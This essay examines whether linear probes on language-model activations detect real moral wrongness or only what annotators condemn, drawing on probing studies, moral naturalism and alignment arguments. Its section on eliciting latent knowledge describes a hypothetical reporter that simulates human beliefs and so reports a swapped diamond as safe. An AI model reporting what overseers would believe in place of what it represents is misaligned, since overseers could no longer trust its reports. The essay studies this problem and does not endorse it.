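# Whether moral probes find what is wrong or what people say is wrong

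## What a moral probe is and what its accuracy leaves open

A moral probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to classify actions as wrong or acceptable. Researchers build one by running sentences such as "I kicked my dog" through the model, recording some of the numbers it computes, and fitting a formula that predicts each action's label from those numbers. The method works well on actions left out of the fitting. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) recovered the correct label for up to 82% of everyday scenarios. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) reached about 99% on a cleaner set.

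It is less clear whether such a probe has found what is wrong or what people say is wrong. Most wrong actions are also ones that people say are wrong, so a classifier that tracks one will usually agree with a classifier that tracks the other. They would disagree where people are mistaken, but the standard datasets contain few such cases, or none that anyone could identify.

### From a sentence to a direction

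A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a second block of units transforms the result. A token's list of numbers at one layer is called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model from Meta on which Kozlowski and colleagues ran their main tests, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

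Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole sentence. Most moral probes therefore use that token's activation, usually from a middle layer, where Ramezani and Xu found right and wrong easiest to separate.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to examine what individual layers contribute. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Logistic regression, the usual choice, then turns the sum into a probability:

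p(wrong) = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, θ is the list of weights (one for each number in h) and b is the constant. The function σ converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe changes only θ and b, not the language model. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies.

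An action from the dataset of Kozlowski and colleagues illustrates the procedure. The sentence "I lied to my supervisor that I was sick to avoid working my shift" is labelled "unacceptable" and has a matched partner in which the speaker really is sick and says so. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that activations had three numbers instead of 4,096.

1. The model processes the lie, and the researcher stores the activation at the last token, say h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0).
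2. The probe's current weights are θ = (1.0, −0.5, 0.8), with b = −0.7. The sum is 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.7 = 2.0, and σ(2.0) is 0.88. The probe gives the lie an 88% chance of being wrong.
3. The label counts as 1, so the error is 0.12. The training step adds a small multiple of 0.12 × h to θ, which raises the score of this activation and of others like it.
4. The honest partner has the activation (0.4, −1.0, −1.1). Its sum is −0.68, which gives 34%. Its label counts as 0, so the step for this sentence moves θ the other way.
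5. After many passes over thousands of actions the weights settle, and the researcher measures accuracy on pairs held back from the start. Kozlowski and colleagues held back 200 of their 4,000 pairs.

There is a simpler recipe that needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of all the wrong actions, averages those of all the acceptable ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ(wrong) − μ(acceptable)

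Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend this difference of means for probes that sort true statements from false ones. They explain that the two methods can disagree because logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the two groups. If the activations also vary with a second feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction, the boundary tilts to avoid the interference, and θ no longer points along truth. The difference of means does not tilt this way. In their experiments, it classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and the directions it found had more influence on the model's answers. Ramezani and Xu compared the two methods on moral data and found logistic regression more accurate in all 12 of their models. The choice of method does little to separate wrongness from condemnation, because both methods learn from the same labels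 and pick up whatever correlates with them.

### The moral direction and later work

The search for such a direction in models of this kind began with Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They worked with BERT, an early language model, without using labels. They put 54 verbs, from "kill" and "murder" to "compliment" and "smile", into questions such as "Should I lie?" and turned each question into a single list of numbers. Then they computed the line along which the 54 points spread out most. This line accounted for about 26% of the total spread and ordered the verbs from bad to good, and they named it the moral direction. A new phrase's score is its position along the line. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4.

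The scores correlated strongly with people's yes-or-no answers, at 0.78 for 29 volunteers at a German university and 0.79 for 234 online participants in ten countries. But when the verbs were picked at random, the correlation was moderate at best and sometimes absent, so human judgment had entered through the choice of verbs even though nobody supplied labels.

Some scores differed from people's opinions. "Eating meat" got −0.6, almost as low as "eating humans", while the online participants put it at 0.8. "Helping old people" got only 0.1, against 0.8 and 0.9 from the two groups of participants. Noise is the simpler explanation for both results, though a vegetarian might take the score for eating meat as a sign that the direction follows something better than majority opinion. Schramowski and colleagues attributed the norms to the unknown people who wrote BERT's training texts, and warned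 that such models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong".

Later work uses larger models and finer labels. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) fitted separate probes for duty, well-being, virtue, justice and common sense in six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe fitted to commonsense scenarios did little better than chance on justice scenarios, which is evidence against a single good-or-bad direction for all moral text. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted six probes, one for each foundation in moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty). The six directions overlapped only partly, with an average cosine of about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0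 means no relation. But these probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so they detect whether a text concerns morality, not whether the act it describes is wrong.

Finer labels are also harder to recover. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports that the best model's activations accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in a ten-number profile of how people categorise moral content. The case for a moral direction still rests mostly on the coarse verdict of wrong or acceptable.

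### Where the labels come from

Most of the coarse labels trace back to ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing what models know about morality. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its commonsense part has about 21,000 first-person scenarios. For the short ones, paid online workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, and it stayed if at least four agreed. The longer ones come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only stories with at least 100 votes, at least 95% of them on one side.

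Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They also collected about 1,000 stories on which the vote was close to even, and published these separately, without labels. A model has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way "according to commonsense moral judgments", so the labels explicitly record what people judge to be wrong. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When workers in India relabelled the short test scenarios, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings more than from culture.

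The other common source is moral psychology, where researchers write short vignettes to study how people judge. Ramezani and Xu pooled 662 of them from experts, students and descriptions of online videos. In one, a tenant bribes a landlord to get an apartment repainted first. The videos came from *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)* (2018), for which McCurrie, Crone and colleagues had 322 American and 253 Australian participants rate a pool of clips. The final set has 69 clips, which viewers reliably judged wrong.

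*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, also leaves out examples whose evaluations disagreed. Kozlowski and colleagues used a language model to write 8,000 actions in pairs, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and AI agents to revise and check them, with no human annotators. The labels are one step further from any person's judgment, but they don't provide an independent way to tell what is wrong, because the model that wrote the actions had learned from human text. Researchers who probe for truth also limit themselves to uncontroversial statements, but they can check a statement about a city's location against a map.

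### Four kinds of action

A probe's high accuracy can mislead for ordinary reasons as well as philosophical ones. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that accuracy means little without a comparison, since probes extract a surprising amount even from random features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the same probe on a control task that it can solve only by memorising. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. After their main analysis, Xu and colleagues found that their probes relied partly on surface features of the ETHICS templates.

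A moral probe may also be responding to badness of any sort. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) located the attention heads that change a model's answers to moral prompts in 14 models, and found that the same heads also change its answers to prompts about rude remarks and imprudent shortcuts. The finding is about the parts of a model that produce an answer, so a probe may still pick up information specific to morality, which the models do contain. But it is a reason to test probes on rude and reckless acts too.

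Suppose a probe passes all these checks. It still has two candidates for what it tracks. One is wrongness. The other is condemnation, the fact that some person or group says or believes that an action is wrong. Take 1,000 actions, and count an action as condemned if most annotators call it wrong:

| | Condemned | Not condemned |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 480 | 30 |
| **Not wrong** | 20 | 470 |

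The numbers are invented, but historical examples for the smaller cells are easy to find. Nearly everyone today would put keeping slaves in a society where hardly anyone objected at the top right. Marrying someone of another race where most neighbours thought it shameful belongs at the bottom left.

"Wrong" is used here in a way that fits different moral theories. It may refer to a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks, or to what people would condemn if they knew more and reasoned better. The table requires only that a given group of annotators can be mistaken. Even someone who thinks wrongness is whatever a society condemns can accept this, because five online workers may misjudge what their society condemns. Someone who thinks nothing is wrong will leave the top row empty and conclude that no probe can have found wrongness.

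Wrongness and condemnation coincide in 950 of the 1,000 cases. A probe that detects only condemnation is therefore 95% accurate about wrongness, and it errs in all 50 cases where the two differ. The usual test can't reveal those errors because its labels are people's verdicts. Scored against these labels, the same probe gets all 1,000 cases right. A probe that detects only wrongness would get 950, so it would look worse even though moral philosophers would prefer it.

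Filtering for agreement makes this gap even smaller. Suppose annotators disagreed sharply over 100 of the actions, including 40 of the 50 split cases, and the dataset's makers remove all 100. Ten split cases remain among 900 actions, so the two probes now classify about 1.1% of the data differently. That is four or five sentences in a test set of 400 actions, the size that Kozlowski and colleagues used. Annotators mostly agree on the ten remaining split cases but are mistaken, so no rule based on agreement can identify them.

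There are therefore three ways to interpret a successful moral probe. On the wrongness reading, the probe detects wrongness itself. On the record reading, it detects condemnation, whether averaged over people, stored separately for each group, or taken from the speaker the model is imitating. On the mixture reading, the model represents both wrongness and condemnation, and the probe's output is a blend of the two. All three readings predict the same output on the 950 actions where wrongness and condemnation coincide. If an act is wrong but nobody condemns it, the wrongness reading predicts a high score, the record reading a low one, and the mixture reading one in between.

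## The case that probes find wrongness itself

Researchers train moral probes on labels that record what people condemn. Someone who thinks the probes find wrongness itself can accept this and still argue that people may condemn acts largely for the features that make them wrong. In the same way, medical students who learn from cases that doctors have diagnosed as measles do learn to recognise measles, as long as the disease prompted most of the diagnoses.

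This argument needs a philosophical account of what wrongness is and how it could cause people's verdicts. It also needs an account of why a model that only predicts text would learn to represent that cause.

### Wrongness as the cause of condemnation

The philosophical part of the case rests on moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts, open to broadly scientific study. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) bases his version on human needs. Some are medical, and others are psychological or social, such as the needs for friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. The goods that satisfy these needs tend to support one another, and arrangements such as mutual respect and political democracy help to keep them together. Boyd calls this bundle a homeostatic cluster and identifies moral goodness with it. On his view, an action is good to the extent that it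 promotes these goods or strengthens the arrangements that hold them together.

Boyd compares goodness to health. No single measurement defines health, and some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill, but health is still a real condition with causes and effects. He works out the account only for goodness and treats obligation and justice as derivative. If the account were extended to wrongness, wrong acts would be, roughly, those that damage the goods in the cluster or the arrangements that sustain them, as violence and deceit do.

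Boyd also explains how such a property could shape what people say. On his theory a word refers to whatever property regulates its use, so "good" refers to the cluster if people's use of the word tends to follow the cluster. He argues that it does, partly because evolution would have equipped people to recognise their own and others' basic needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains that naturalists use this kind of account against a sceptical challenge from Gilbert Harman, who held that people's moral beliefs are explained by their psychological attitudes rather than by moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist, replied that Hitler's being evil explains both what he did and why people think he was evil.

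Applied to moral probes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Wrongness consists in natural features such as harm and deceit.
2. These features explain much of why many different groups condemn the same acts.
3. A model that learns to predict text about actions comes to represent the features, because they help to predict the verdicts.
4. A probe trained on verdicts finds that representation, and so finds wrongness.

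The record reading is close to Harman's position, since it explains the probe's output by people's attitudes alone.

This argument depends largely on naturalism. Someone who rejects naturalism can agree that the probe detects harm and deceit but deny that it detects wrongness, because on their view the harm in an act is at most a reason why the act is wrong.

Even for a naturalist, it is unclear whether the moral verdicts of different societies have a single cause. The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosophers Horgan and Timmons. On a planet called Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to guide action and to praise and blame, as people on Earth do, but different properties regulate their use of the words. Boyd's theory of reference implies that the two populations are talking about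 different things and so can't disagree, though intuitively they do. The entry adds that real societies seem to differ in just this way. If so, a probe fitted to the verdicts of English-speaking annotators may have found the cause of those annotators' verdicts, while condemnation in other societies has a different cause.

Boyd answers that people can have very different conceptions of the same thing. He points out that translators identify a foreign word as a moral term by noticing that people use it to discuss human goods and harms. This makes a shared cause plausible for assault and theft. It is less convincing for rules about food, dress or obedience, which are less closely connected to anyone's needs.

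Mistaken moral judgments raise a separate problem. People once widely accepted the divine right of kings, and Boyd agrees that the interests of kings and aristocrats shaped that belief. He replies that the doctrine could persuade other people only because moral language was connected to their real needs in other contexts. On this view, the words kept their reference even while people misapplied them. This defence works better for words than for probes, because on the wrongness reading a probe should give a high score to a wrong act that nobody condemns. A direction could refer to wrongness in Boyd's sense and still give a low score to every wrong act the annotators approved of.

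### One variable for many speakers

If harm and deceit cause most condemnation, a model could learn to predict condemnation either by detecting them or by memorising who condemns what. Memorising takes up a lot of the model's capacity, which is a reason to expect the model to detect harm and deceit instead.

Suppose that the training text contains verdicts from 50 groups on 1,000 actions. Storing a separate list for each group takes one bit (a yes or a no) per action, or 50,000 bits. Now suppose that each group departs from a common list on only 5% of the actions. The model can store the common list once, in 1,000 bits, and record each group's 50 exceptions in about 290 bits. The total is about 15,500 bits, less than a third of what separate lists require. The saving disappears on questions where groups differ from the common list half the time, because recording the exceptions then takes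 as many bits as writing a new list. So compression favours a shared variable where most speakers agree, but gives no reason to expect one on contested issues.

The shared variable in this example is only a majority verdict. The case that a model represents wrongness is stronger when the model has to judge new actions. A rule that derives verdicts from harm, deceit and similar features covers new actions, which a list of 1,000 verdicts does not, and it may also take less space than the list. If Boyd is right about what wrongness is, the most compact rule is one that computes wrongness.

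But training rewards a model for predicting people's verdicts, including mistaken ones. Suppose wrongness and condemnation differ on 50 of 1,000 actions, as in the invented table that compared them. A model that represented only wrongness would mispredict people's verdicts on all 50, and further training would push it to represent whatever else explains those verdicts, such as custom or self-interest. It might end up with a variable for wrongness and a set of corrections for each group, or equally with a single variable that includes the most common corrections and so represents condemnation rather than wrongness.

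### Moral directions in base models

If a shared moral variable comes from predicting text, it should already exist in base models, which have had no further training to act as assistants. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined seven base models and their assistant versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The study used about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation except liberty. Each foundation's direction was the difference in mean activation between its scenarios and breaches of social convention. The directions were then tested on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

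All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, so some moral structure does come from text prediction alone. The separation was slight in places, and the bar for counting it was low. At the best layer for each direction and model, a post about the foundation had to outscore a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Assistant training then changed the directions unevenly, strengthening care in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and weakening all five foundations in Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

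These directions also affect the models' answers. Yu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of each direction to the activations while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added.

Another result fits Boyd's picture well. Yu and colleagues broke some of the directions down with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few simpler features. In the Llama assistant model, the care direction broke down into some features that respond to physical suffering and others that respond to emotional distress. A naturalist would expect natural features like these to underlie a moral verdict. In 17 of the 20 cases compared, steering with just the ten most relevant features moved the answers more than steering with the whole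 direction did.

The choice of comparison text also supports the wrongness reading. People disapprove of breaches of convention too, so a direction that separates moral violations from conventional ones is not merely a direction for disapproval. However, a moral probe separates wrong acts from acceptable ones, which this direction does not do.

The steering results are also ambiguous because steering might have changed the models' estimates of what is wrong, or it might have changed which sort of person they were imitating. The questionnaire measures what a respondent values, and steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology, matching the link in people between conservatism and valuing loyalty, authority and sanctity. A change in the sort of person being imitated would more easily explain the political shift.

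### Moral topic and general goodness

Five separate foundation directions don't yet show a single property of wrongness. Reblitz-Richardson measured how similar such directions are in three base models from the research institute Ai2. Each of the six probes had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for fitting and 8 for testing, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and subject. The six directions had an average cosine of 0.26, which is modest but far higher than the 0.013 for probes built in the same way for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

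The two cosines can be interpreted by treating each direction as the sum of a component that all six share and a remainder unrelated to the others. A cosine of 0.26 then means that the shared component makes up about a quarter of each moral direction's squared length, compared with about 1% for the non-moral concepts. The overlap among the moral directions also appears early in training, well before the probes reach full accuracy.

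The shared component may mark only that a sentence has a moral topic, not that it describes something wrong. The fitting does not penalise a probe for giving a rescue the same score as a robbery, since both differ from a neutral sentence. Reblitz-Richardson also leaves open that the component marks emotional charge.

In a second experiment in the same work, Reblitz-Richardson fitted probes to 15 kinds of moral dilemma, each setting two moral foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy on average, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the foundations rather than a settled judgment. A probe can evidently detect moral content very well even in cases that come with no verdict.

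Probes trained on wrong and acceptable actions are not confounded by topic, because both classes concern morality. They could still pick up goodness of any kind. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart in *Value Entanglement*. They took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.40 for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On a scale from −10 to 10, the Qwen model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. The large closed models in the study did not confuse morality with grammar.

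This confusion, which Cho and colleagues call value entanglement, runs mostly one way, from morality to grammar. The Qwen model's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly, at 0.97, and had almost no relation to grammar. In the model's activations, at the layer where the two kinds of value overlapped most, immoral content moved a sentence along the grammar direction, but bad grammar did not reliably move it along the moral direction. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the activations, the model rated grammar and estimated the prices of objects more accurately. Entanglement is therefore a bigger problem for grammar probes than for moral probes, and it gives little reason to think that moral probes detect goodness in general.

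Cho and colleagues suspect that entanglement arises because people use "good" and similar words for many kinds of value, so concepts that predict the same words come to share a representation. Base models were just as entangled as assistants, which fits this explanation. This is some evidence that models merge things that predict similar text. But if the suspicion is right, what gets merged depends on words of praise and blame, which are a record of what people say. The number of parameters also made almost no difference to the degree of entanglement, which suggests that the cause was not the shortage of space that the compression argument relies on in its simplest form.

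Boyd's version of naturalism is compatible with partial overlap between kinds of wrongdoing, since it treats wrongness as a cluster with several parts. It is harder to reconcile with one result from Xu and colleagues. When their probes transferred poorly from one part of ETHICS to another, they still gave their mistaken answers with high confidence. If each probe had found one ingredient of wrongness, we would expect uncertain outputs on scenarios where that ingredient plays no role. The probes more likely relied on the wording of the dataset's templates.

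### Across languages and styles of reasoning

A common cause should have effects in more than one language. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Straight and Narrow*, using English and Chinese sentences and the Llama 3.1 models. Their sentences share an opening and end in either a virtue or a vice. For instance, a narrator at an animal shelter either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. Five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice, give ten categories. For each category, they fitted one probe in English and one in Chinese to separate that category from the other nine, then tested each probe on the other language.

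| Transfer between English and Chinese | Categories |
|---|---|
| Good in both directions | Sanctity (vice) |
| Better from Chinese to English | Care (virtue and vice), fairness (virtue), loyalty (vice) |
| Better from English to Chinese | Authority (virtue), sanctity (virtue) |
| Poor in both directions | Fairness (vice), loyalty (virtue), authority (vice) |

The gaps were large. For care, the Chinese probes did about 28 percentage points better on English than the English probes did on Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese concept is broader because it draws on the Confucian ideal of *ren*, or benevolence. The probes may instead have learned two vocabularies of different breadth, since the sentence endings contain keywords from an English and a Chinese moral dictionary.

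The results are nearly the opposite of what would support the common-cause argument. Harm and cheating have the clearest connection to human needs everywhere, yet the probe for cheating transferred poorly between languages, and the probe for care transferred only one way. Ideas of degradation and impurity, which one might expect to vary with culture, transferred best. But the test is indirect, because a probe that separates cheating from nine other moral categories detects a kind of moral subject matter. It could fail in Chinese even if the model had a single direction for wrongness in both languages.

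Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, isolated the verdict more directly. Shi took scenarios from ETHICS and two similar collections and asked whether the action in each was acceptable, once citing a social rule and once in light of the outcomes for those involved. In three assistant models, one direction tracked the verdict, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91, and another tracked the style of the question. The scenarios' positions along the two directions were nearly uncorrelated, with correlations below 0.04.

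This is better evidence for a general verdict direction than the foundation probes provide. Only the rule-based question states a norm, so a direction that works for both questions is not simply detecting a norm in the prompt. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi balanced the dataset so that a question's style gives no clue to the verdict, and tracking one would not have helped a probe predict the other. Adding the style direction to the activations also changed the models' verdicts substantially, so the two directions are not separate in their effects. The style probe itself reached only 59.4% on 32 newly written items, below the 75% that a simple keyword search achieved. The verdict labels come from the source collections and so record human judgments.

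Even if better experiments removed all these confounds and found one verdict direction that held across foundations, languages and styles of reasoning, widely shared condemnation would produce the same direction. English and Chinese writers both condemn murder and theft, whether they reason from rules or from results. A defender of the wrongness reading can reply that this agreement needs a cause and that harm is the obvious one. Yu and colleagues found features for suffering, which suggests that models represent harm. But a model can represent both harm and the condemnation it causes, and a probe trained on verdicts may have found either.

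We can only tell whether a probe finds wrongness or what people say is wrong by testing it on acts that have the features of wrongness but that the training text does not condemn. Slave-keeping, the standard example of a wrong that whole societies accepted, is no longer such an act because nearly everyone who writes about it today condemns it.

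## The case that probes find what people condemn

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts text, most of which people wrote. According to the record reading, this is enough to explain what a moral probe finds. Information about which people condemn which acts helps a model predict what people will write, so the model comes to represent condemnation. It would develop a separate variable for wrongness only if that variable improved its predictions further.

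### What training rewards

At each step of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that follows. Suppose a letter to a newspaper breaks off after "Living together before marriage is". The best guess at the next word depends on who wrote the letter. The model has no direct evidence of the writer's beliefs, but Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that it can infer them from the earlier text and use them to predict the rest.

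To work out how much this helps, suppose three groups comment equally often on some action and condemn it in 90%, 80% and 10% of their comments.

1. A model that can't tell the groups apart does best by predicting condemnation with a probability of 0.6. Its average penalty is 0.97 bits per comment, almost as bad as the 1 bit it would get from guessing 50–50.
2. A model that recognises the groups predicts 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1. Its penalties are 0.47, 0.72 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.55.
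3. Now suppose that the second model also represents whether the action is really wrong. Its best predictions are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so its penalty is still 0.55.

Recognising the group saves 0.42 bits per comment, while recognising wrongness saves nothing. In symbols:

p(verdict | action, writer, wrongness) = p(verdict | action, writer)

This equation describes a model that has already learned how each group judges the action. When the action is unfamiliar, representing wrongness might still help the model predict those judgments, as in the compression argument for the wrongness reading. A defender of the record reading can answer that the model needs only the features people react to and the weight each group gives them. Suppose one group condemns mainly harm and another mainly disobedience. A model that represents both features and both sets of weights can predict either group's verdict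 on a new action. There may also be a correct set of weights, but learning it improves the predictions only if some writers use it.

### The test for trees

In *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao (2023) makes a similar argument about the ordinary concept of a tree. Gao points out that people decide whether something is a tree by applying a test, and that a good enough fake passes it. A model that predicts what people say needs to reproduce this test, including its mistakes. If hotel guests mistake a plastic palm for a real one, a model that relied on what the object really is would mispredict their comments.

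People also improve their tests, for instance by studying biology. So one could define a real tree as anything that would pass the test people would eventually arrive at. Gao doubts that this is always well defined, because the improvement might never settle, settle on the wrong thing or take an extremely long time. Even where it is well defined, that final test predicts what people say now much less well than their current test does.

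Gao once hoped that a model trained on enough human text would learn human values, and that engineers would then only have to find them inside it. The tree argument undermines this hope because, as with trees, people's fallible procedure for judging is what helps a model predict them. The same argument applies to wrongness. Defining wrongness as what better-informed people would condemn is the moral counterpart of the improved test for trees, and all three of Gao's doubts apply to it too.

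Training on human feedback, which developers use to turn base models into assistants, doesn't obviously help. A reader of Gao's post suggested that a model rewarded for human approval in a real environment would have to learn how human concepts correspond to real things. Gao replied that the approval comes from the same fallible test, so a papier-mâché tree could also be approved. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on AI alignment theory, applies the point to value judgments, arguing that where people label bad things "good", training selects for a system that does the same.

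### Direct translators and human simulators

The tree argument concerns what a model represents, and a related argument concerns what a probe would find even if the model represented the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, works out what a camera in the vault will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on their own answers in situations simple enough for them to follow.

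Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms and reports what people should believe. The human simulator works out what people would believe if they watched the video. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor has to represent the swap to predict the video correctly. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

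If people answer every training question correctly, both reporters get the same score and training might produce either. But any mistake people make favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies it. A moral probe is a simple reporter trained on people's verdicts, so mistaken verdicts favour a probe that simulates the annotators.

Better-informed annotators would not remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from someone who has tampered with the camera and so knows more than anyone watching. But the reporter could then learn to simulate a more careful human observer. Likewise, a probe trained on moral philosophers' verdicts might detect what philosophers condemn.

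The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 further proposals for obtaining a direct translator and gives a counterexample to each of the main families. Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is simpler than translating. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is happening, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a hacked camera only makes it look safe. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random among the possibilities that fit the video. A lot therefore depends on whether simulation is simpler than translation, which is not obvious for morality, because a rule based on harm may be simpler than a full account of what annotators think.

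Applying this distinction to morality also goes beyond what its inventors intended. They considered only concrete questions that are not "philosophically fraught", and in their example people go wrong only because they lack a fact. Some moral errors also come from lacking a fact. An annotator who has never heard of infant botulism may approve of giving honey to a six-month-old baby, while a model trained on medical text represents the danger. A direct translator could use that information. But people in slave-holding societies knew that slaves suffered and approved of slavery anyway. Here the direct translator can report that slavery was wrong only if the model represents wrongness as well as the facts, or if naturalists are right that wrongness consists in some of those facts.

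### Three versions of the record

"What people condemn" could mean several things when people disagree. Let c_g(x) be the rate at which group g condemns action x. We can split it into a term that all groups share and an offset for each group:

c_g(x) = m(x) + d_g(x)

Here m(x) is the average over the groups, and d_g(x) is how far group g departs from it. The three groups in the earlier example have these values:

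| Group | Condemnation, c | Shared term, m | Offset, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

On the first version of the record reading, the probe finds average condemnation. It gives the action about 0.6 regardless of who is speaking.

In the second version, the model stores each group's verdict separately, and the probe finds the one that best matches its labels. A probe trained on group A's verdicts gives about 0.9, even when the model processes a text by a member of group C.

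In the third version, the activation contains the verdict of the speaker the model is imitating. The same probe would then output about 0.9 for a text in the voice of group A and about 0.1 for one in the voice of group C. Relevant evidence comes from experiments in which the outputs of truth probes change with a character's opinion, and from others that give the model a persona to adopt.

On the second and third versions, whether the representation classifies an act as wrong depends on whose view the model is representing. A direction that classifies acts the same way regardless of perspective would therefore be evidence against those versions. It could still represent how much people condemn an act on average, since that average doesn't change with perspective either.

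The second and third versions can also both be true of one model. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, found something similar in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with the name of an imaginary speaker, and each operator had two meanings. One speaker might use a symbol for addition, while another used it for subtraction. For each operator, the researchers picked one meaning at random and called it true. Some speakers nearly always used the true meanings and others rarely did.

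Joshi and colleagues then probed the activations at the equals sign, before the model answered. They used four speakers whom the model had never seen use the operator.

| Answer the probe had to recover | Accuracy across the four speakers | Accuracy for an unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92–100% | 45–48% |
| False | 79–96% | 24–25% |

The model apparently computed both answers for every speaker and then output the one that fit the speaker. A language model could handle moral verdicts the same way, by storing several groups' verdicts and producing the one that fits the current speaker.

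In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict that the model was about to answer truthfully about operators the probe had not seen. The probe did better, and its results were more consistent, when some speakers were truthful about all the operators than when each speaker was truthful about different ones. So the model seems to develop a general truth variable only when there is a recognisable group of truthful speakers. Because the researchers chose the operators' true meanings at random, "true" in this experiment amounts to "what this group of speakers says".

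If moral learning works like this, a model could form a general variable for wrongness when writers with good moral judgment resemble one another in other ways. The variable would then record what those writers condemn, and it would fail on any wrong that all of them accept. Joshi and colleagues accept a similar limit for truth. On their hypothesis, a model could not generalise to contexts where the training data contain no truthful statements. But true and false answers were equally easy to compute in their toy setting, so it does not test the wrongness reading's assumption that the correct rule is simpler.

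### Whether the shared term is more than an average

We can split any set of numbers into a mean and offsets, so the same formula can't support identifying m(x) with wrongness, as a defender of the wrongness reading might. To show that a model uses m(x) as a separate variable, researchers would have to find a part of its activity that raises or lowers the predictions for all the groups together.

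Hu and colleagues provide some evidence of shared structure. They describe the moral representations of English and Chinese in the middle layers as "shared yet different", which roughly fits a shared term plus offsets. However, their probes sorted sentences into moral categories and did not measure how strongly speakers of either language condemn anything.

An average also depends on how much each group contributes to it. Suppose group C writes 80% of the training text and the other two groups write 10% each. Weighted by text, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.25, although nobody has changed their mind and the action is the same. The action's wrongness would not depend on how much each group publishes. In practice, as Yu and colleagues note, English-centred training text can skew models toward the values of Western, educated and rich societies.

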